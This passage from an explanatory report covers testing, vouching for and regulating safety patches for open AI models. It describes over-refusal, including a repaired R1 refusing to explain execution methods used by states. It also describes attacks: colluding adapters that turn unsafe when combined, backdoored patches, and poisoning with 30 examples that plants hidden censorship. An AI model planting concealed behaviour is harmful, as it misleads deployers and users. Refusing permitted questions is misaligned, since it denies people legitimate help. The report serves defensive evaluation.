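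A server setting can have the same effect without any change to the model's files. To save memory, many servers compress the stored record of the conversation that the model uses as it writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 11 models. Refusals collapsed when the record was compressed to 6 bits in a Qwen model, but not until 2 bits in a Gemma model. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the collapse. The final round of tests therefore has to run on the company's real server.

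### Testing patches together

The company may already use an adapter for its own products. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters at full strength to a Llama model. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school maths problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming. Its performance on harder maths problems hardly changed, so a user who ran only one test of general ability could easily have missed the damage.

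Halving the strength of every adapter brought scores back to 70.5% in school maths and 56.1% in programming. This is a simple fix for ordinary adapters, but a safety patch at half strength may repair much less, so the company would have to run the first set of prompts again.

Before testing a patch's effects, a user should check that it meaningfully changes the model's weights and that it was made for the base model its listing names. Aharon and colleagues found one adapter that changed the weights so little that it did nothing. Another was listed for Llama 3.1 but was made for Llama 3, and including it roughly doubled the apparent damage to the model's school maths performance. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, 7.5% passed both checks. Of those that loaded, 66% had a mismatched base model.

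Safety skills can also interfere with each other. Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade how harmful a request is. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but became worse at grading. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues had earlier shown in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that common merging methods can pass one model's unsafe behaviour on to the merged model.

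An attacker can exploit this. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that seem harmless one at a time but make a model unsafe when a user combines them. Five adapters allow 31 combinations, but the company needs to test only those it will run.

### Private prompts, second opinions and monitoring

The company could write 200 prompts of its own, based on real questions, and keep them off public sites and out of bug reports so that no maker can train on them. It should also use a judge that runs on its own computers.

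Private prompts become less reliable as the company tests more patches on them. If it tries 20 useless patches and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company should therefore choose a patch with half of its prompts and confirm the choice with the other half. In Kaya's study, for example, a compressed Qwen3 model seemed to have become much more compliant on the first set of jailbreak prompts, by about as much as the Llama model had become more cautious. On 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

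A second tester can find mistakes that the first can't see, such as a wrong chat template or a patch that never loaded. The second test is most useful if the tester writes new prompts and uses a different judge, because two testers with the same judge will share its errors. Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 answers. The judges disagreed on one answer in ten, but none of the dangerous combinations turned out to be safe.

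After installing the patch, the company has to keep monitoring the assistant. Staff could read 100 random conversations about medicines each week. If 1% of answers are dangerous, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. For a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, the chance within four weeks is only 4%, so the company also needs an easy way for customers and staff to report bad answers. It should repeat a fixed set of test prompts whenever the model, the patch, the compression or the server software changes.

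A company that deploys a patched model should record which versions of the model and patch were running in each conversation. When a customer reports a dangerous answer, staff can replay the conversation several times with the patch and several times without it to see whether the patch caused the answer.

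## Who should vouch for a patch, and who answers if it fails?

No single party is well placed to vouch for a safety patch. The base model's developer knows the model best but has little reason to maintain an old one, while the hub reaches nearly every user but can't test millions of files. Whoever vouches also has to say what they mean by "safe". In 2025 several publishers released repaired versions of the same Chinese model, and some removed refusals that others strengthened. If a patch fails, the company that installed it will usually have to answer to its customers, because EU law places few obligations on someone who makes a small patch and gives it away.

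### Four possible vouchers

Suppose Medsafe Lab wants someone else to sign a statement that its medicines patch is fit to use.

| Voucher | What it knows | What it gains or risks | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model's developer | Its training data and private tests | Its reputation, but little income from an old model | Most users of the model |
| The hub | Which account uploaded the file, and when | More use of the hub, and blame for a bad badge | Everyone who downloads there |
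| An independent evaluator | The results of its own tests | Fees, perhaps from the patch maker | Users who have heard of it |
| A group of users or distributors | How the patch works on their own systems | Their own systems, which run the patch | Their members or customers |

The model's developer could check a patch against records and test questions that nobody else has. But it may not agree that the behaviour the patch changes is a fault, and endorsing an outsider's patch would mean admitting one. A developer also usually gains more by moving users to its newest model.

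The hub has by far the widest reach. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Spending ten minutes on each model would take staff 500,000 hours, or more than 250 years of full-time work for one person. Automatic tests would be faster, but somebody has to specify what each patch should repair. Users would also rely on one organisation for both the file and the check on it, and the July 2026 intrusion showed that outsiders can get into the hub's systems.

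An independent evaluator is the best judge of what a patch does, because it can test with secret questions and has no patch of its own to defend. But if patch makers pay for the evaluation and choose the evaluator, they could look for a lenient one. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Makers who give their patches away may not be able to pay an evaluator at all.

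The best precedent for a group is Linux distributions such as Debian, which maintain thousands of programs that other people wrote. When someone finds a security flaw, Debian's team usually adapts the fix to the older version that its users run, even if the program's author supports only the newest one. Distributions also share details of unpublished flaws on a private mailing list for up to two weeks so they can prepare fixes together. They have a strong reason to be careful because they run the software themselves.

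The best argument against relying on such maintainers is Debian's predictable keys, discovered in 2008. In 2006 a Debian maintainer, trying to fix a warning from a checking tool, removed some lines from a security library. Those lines had supplied most of the randomness used to generate keys, and for about 20 months there were only some 32,000 possible keys of each type. The maintainer made this mistake despite having the source code and asking the library's developers about the change beforehand, and a group that maintains someone else's model has much less information to work with.

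Several groups could reduce this risk by testing a patch separately and co-signing it. Suppose five hospitals each run 300 of their own prompts and see no dangerous answers. Their 1,500 combined tests put the likely failure rate below about 0.2%, compared with 1% for one hospital. This works only if the tests are independent. The hospitals must also use the same base model and have time to run the tests, so most small patches will probably never be co-signed this way.

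The parties vouching for a patch would be more reliable if each signed only for what it can check. A hub can confirm the publisher's account and an evaluator can report a test result, without either having to declare the patch "safe".

### What Hugging Face's rules and new owner mean for patches

Hugging Face already makes some judgements about models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The ban depends on what a model is designed for, so removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily break it. In July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down one model marketed for offensive hacking but left up others by the same maker, and it did not answer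 Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

A hub's rule against patches designed to do harm does little to help someone choose a safety patch. The rule allows a patch that has no effect, or one that makes an assistant refuse every question about medicines, because neither is designed to do harm. A backdoored patch would presumably break the rule, but the hub could act only after somebody had found the backdoor.

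The hub's badges are also easy to misread. Some organisations' pages have a "Verified" label, which is about who runs the account. The same word beside a change to a repository refers only to that change's GPG signature. Neither label means anyone has tested the model.

NVIDIA agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require NVIDIA's hardware. But NVIDIA is also the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. If the hub began to vouch for patches after the sale, NVIDIA would be judging patches to its own models and to its competitors'. Still, Huang writes that NVIDIA can help improve safety and model evaluation on the hub, and it could certainly afford more testing than Hugging Face can.

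*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether NVIDIA would control a key distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals. The sale had not closed by 4 December, and *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it still needs regulators' approval.

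### One publisher's repair, another's censorship

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of a model that publishers have "repaired" in conflicting ways. The original avoids many questions about Chinese politics and answers many harmful requests, and publishers disagreed about which of these needed fixing.

| Version of R1 | Publisher | What the publisher wanted to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, an American AI search company | Refusals and evasions on political topics |
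| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | The same refusals, and harmful answers |
| RealSafe-R1 | Academic researchers | Harmful answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | China Unicom, a telecoms company | Harmful answers, including "violation of values" |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Huawei and Zhejiang University | Harmful answers, including politically sensitive content |

The last two are different models with the same name, so someone who asks a colleague for "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" could get either.

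Perplexity's *R1 1776* presents the model of the same name as R1 without Chinese Communist Party censorship and reports no loss of reasoning ability. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored but that three other models had not treated as unsafe. R1 1776 censored none of them. R1 had rarely refused outright and in 97.3% of cases gave a stock answer favourable to China, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the censorship.

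R1 1776 answered more questions than the original R1, but it was not more accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got the original to answer most of the censored prompts, then asked two AI judges which model's answers were more factual. One judge chose the original 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described a dissident as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

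Huawei wanted nearly the opposite. Baptista of Reuters reports that the company called its version "nearly 100% successful" against harms including toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. The rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests. Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect "socialist values", so an assistant without such safeguards might be illegal to offer there. Baptista reports that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project.

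A single safety score can hide this disagreement. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested China Unicom's versions on a benchmark with "violation of values" as one of its five areas. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, puts terrorism and violence in that area, but also separatism and inciting subversion of state power. After the repair, refusals of risky questions rose about 18%, while harmful answers fell only 1.45%. Most of the new refusals therefore seem to have replaced answers the benchmark hadn't counted as harmful.

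Some safety patches do more than enforce one side's politics. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of an older set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, largely because many were harmful in themselves. A repair can also remove political refusals while keeping refusals of harmful requests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the model answers previously blocked questions about as often as R1 1776 but gives fewer harmful answers than either R1 1776 or the original R1. Microsoft still warns that the model's political answers may conflict with local laws.

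Some cases outside politics are disputed too. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) gives "What are ways of executing a person?" as an example of a harmful query. The original R1 listed methods that countries have used, and the repaired model refused. A law student writing about the death penalty would call that over-refusal. Some of the company's customers might want a medicines patch to block questions about abortion pills, while others would consider the block a dangerous fault.

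A patch could also add censorship that its description doesn't mention. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a Qwen model. The trained model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its maths and science scores hardly changed. Anyone who vouches for a patch should therefore publish examples of what the patched model now refuses and name the behaviour they tested, in terms specific enough for users to agree or disagree with, such as "refuses to recommend overdoses, still explains normal doses".

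### Can a patch point to a numbered flaw?

Software developers can usually name the flaw a patch repairs. The CVE programme, run by the non-profit organisation MITRE, gives each publicly known flaw a number and a record that lists the affected versions. The malicious release of guardrails-ai is CVE-2026-45758, and anyone can use that number to check whether a security notice and a new version concern the same problem.

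This system covers the code around a model better than the model's behaviour. CVE's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. That definition clearly covers a model-loading library that runs an attacker's code, but it does not obviously cover an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose to a customer who isn't trying to exploit it.

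Other projects fill part of the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer effort, assigns ID numbers to failures of AI models, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. But there still seems to be no numbering system that model developers, hubs and patch makers all use.

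Medsafe Lab could create a useful record without waiting for one. It would contain:

- the digest of the base model, with the chat template and settings used
- a description of the behaviour, such as "recommends more than the maximum dose"
- the failure rate, say 120 of 500 prompts, and how the lab judged the answers
- a few public examples, with the remaining prompts kept for independent testers

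The lab's signed patch record could then give the flaw's number and the result, "reduced from 24% to 6%". Calling the flaw "fixed" would be misleading, because a patch rarely removes a behaviour completely.

The list of affected models is harder to write. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, and Naseh and colleagues found that these censored at most 0.3% of the prompts that R1 always censored. A flaw in one model is weak evidence of the same flaw in related models, so someone has to test each of them. The record should also describe behaviour without saying whether it is a fault, so that Perplexity and Huawei could cite the same record while making opposite changes.

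### When does a patch maker become a provider under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the duties are lighter for open models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider too if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

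An adapter comes nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × weights × tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the original took

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If Medsafe Lab trains its adapter for 300 steps of 32 examples, with 500 tokens each, it uses 4.8 million tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 4.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

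The patch is about a million times below the threshold. When the original model's training compute is unknown, the guidelines use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model. The patch is more than 100,000 times below that as well. Even Microsoft's full retraining of R1 was probably thousands of times below the first threshold. It used about 460,000 examples, or some 460 million tokens if each example had 1,000, while DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

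Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the computation figure is only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A patch could in theory have such an effect with little computation. The figure is also a poor measure of danger, since Lelle's backdoor needed only about 20 poisoned examples.

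The threshold does not apply to developers who change their own models. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), such changes are part of the same model's lifecycle, so Meta would remain the provider of a Llama model after patching it.

The Act separately regulates AI systems built on models. If the company started using its assistant to decide which patients need emergency care first, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, no matter how small the patch was.

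The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June. The amendments have since entered into force. According to the Slovenian report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*, they change some deadlines and reduce paperwork. The one-third figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

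### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, which includes companies that give software away as part of a commercial activity. Under the regulation's original timetable:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it, with more detail within 72 hours.
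- From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely, check components made by others, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. If this rule applied to models, a company that fixed its own copy would have to offer the fix to others.

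The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as software foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. From December 2027 a steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some flaws and incidents, but it does not face fines. A university that maintained Medsafe Lab's patch for years might count as a steward. A volunteer who publishes a patch and earns nothing from it has almost no duties.

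It is unclear how far any of this applies to a patch. The Act defines software as computer code, and an adapter is a file of numbers, so it may not count as software. The Act also treats a flaw as a vulnerability only if a cyber threat could exploit it. A backdoor fits that definition much better than a bad answer about ibuprofen does. The loading tool is plainly software, and so is an app that contains the patched assistant.

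The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others attest to the security of open-source software. A group of hospitals wanting to co-sign patches might eventually use such a programme if the Commission extends it to model files.

### Who answers to the customer?

Suppose the patched assistant recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, who takes it and ends up in hospital. The company could try to blame Medsafe Lab, but common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide files "as is", without any warranty. For MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft also lists medical advice as outside the model's intended use and tells operators to add human review in high-stakes settings.

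Courts have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It covers software and AI systems in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for the defect, not the volunteer who wrote the software. Courts will have to decide whether an answer from an online assistant counts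 as a defective product.

A company that wants someone else to share the risk needs a contract. Many businesses pay Red Hat to maintain Linux software they could download for free, partly so that somebody has to respond when it breaks. A distributor could sell a similar service for model patches by testing them on a customer's base model and accepting a stated share of the liability, so that it would lose money if it vouched for a bad patch.
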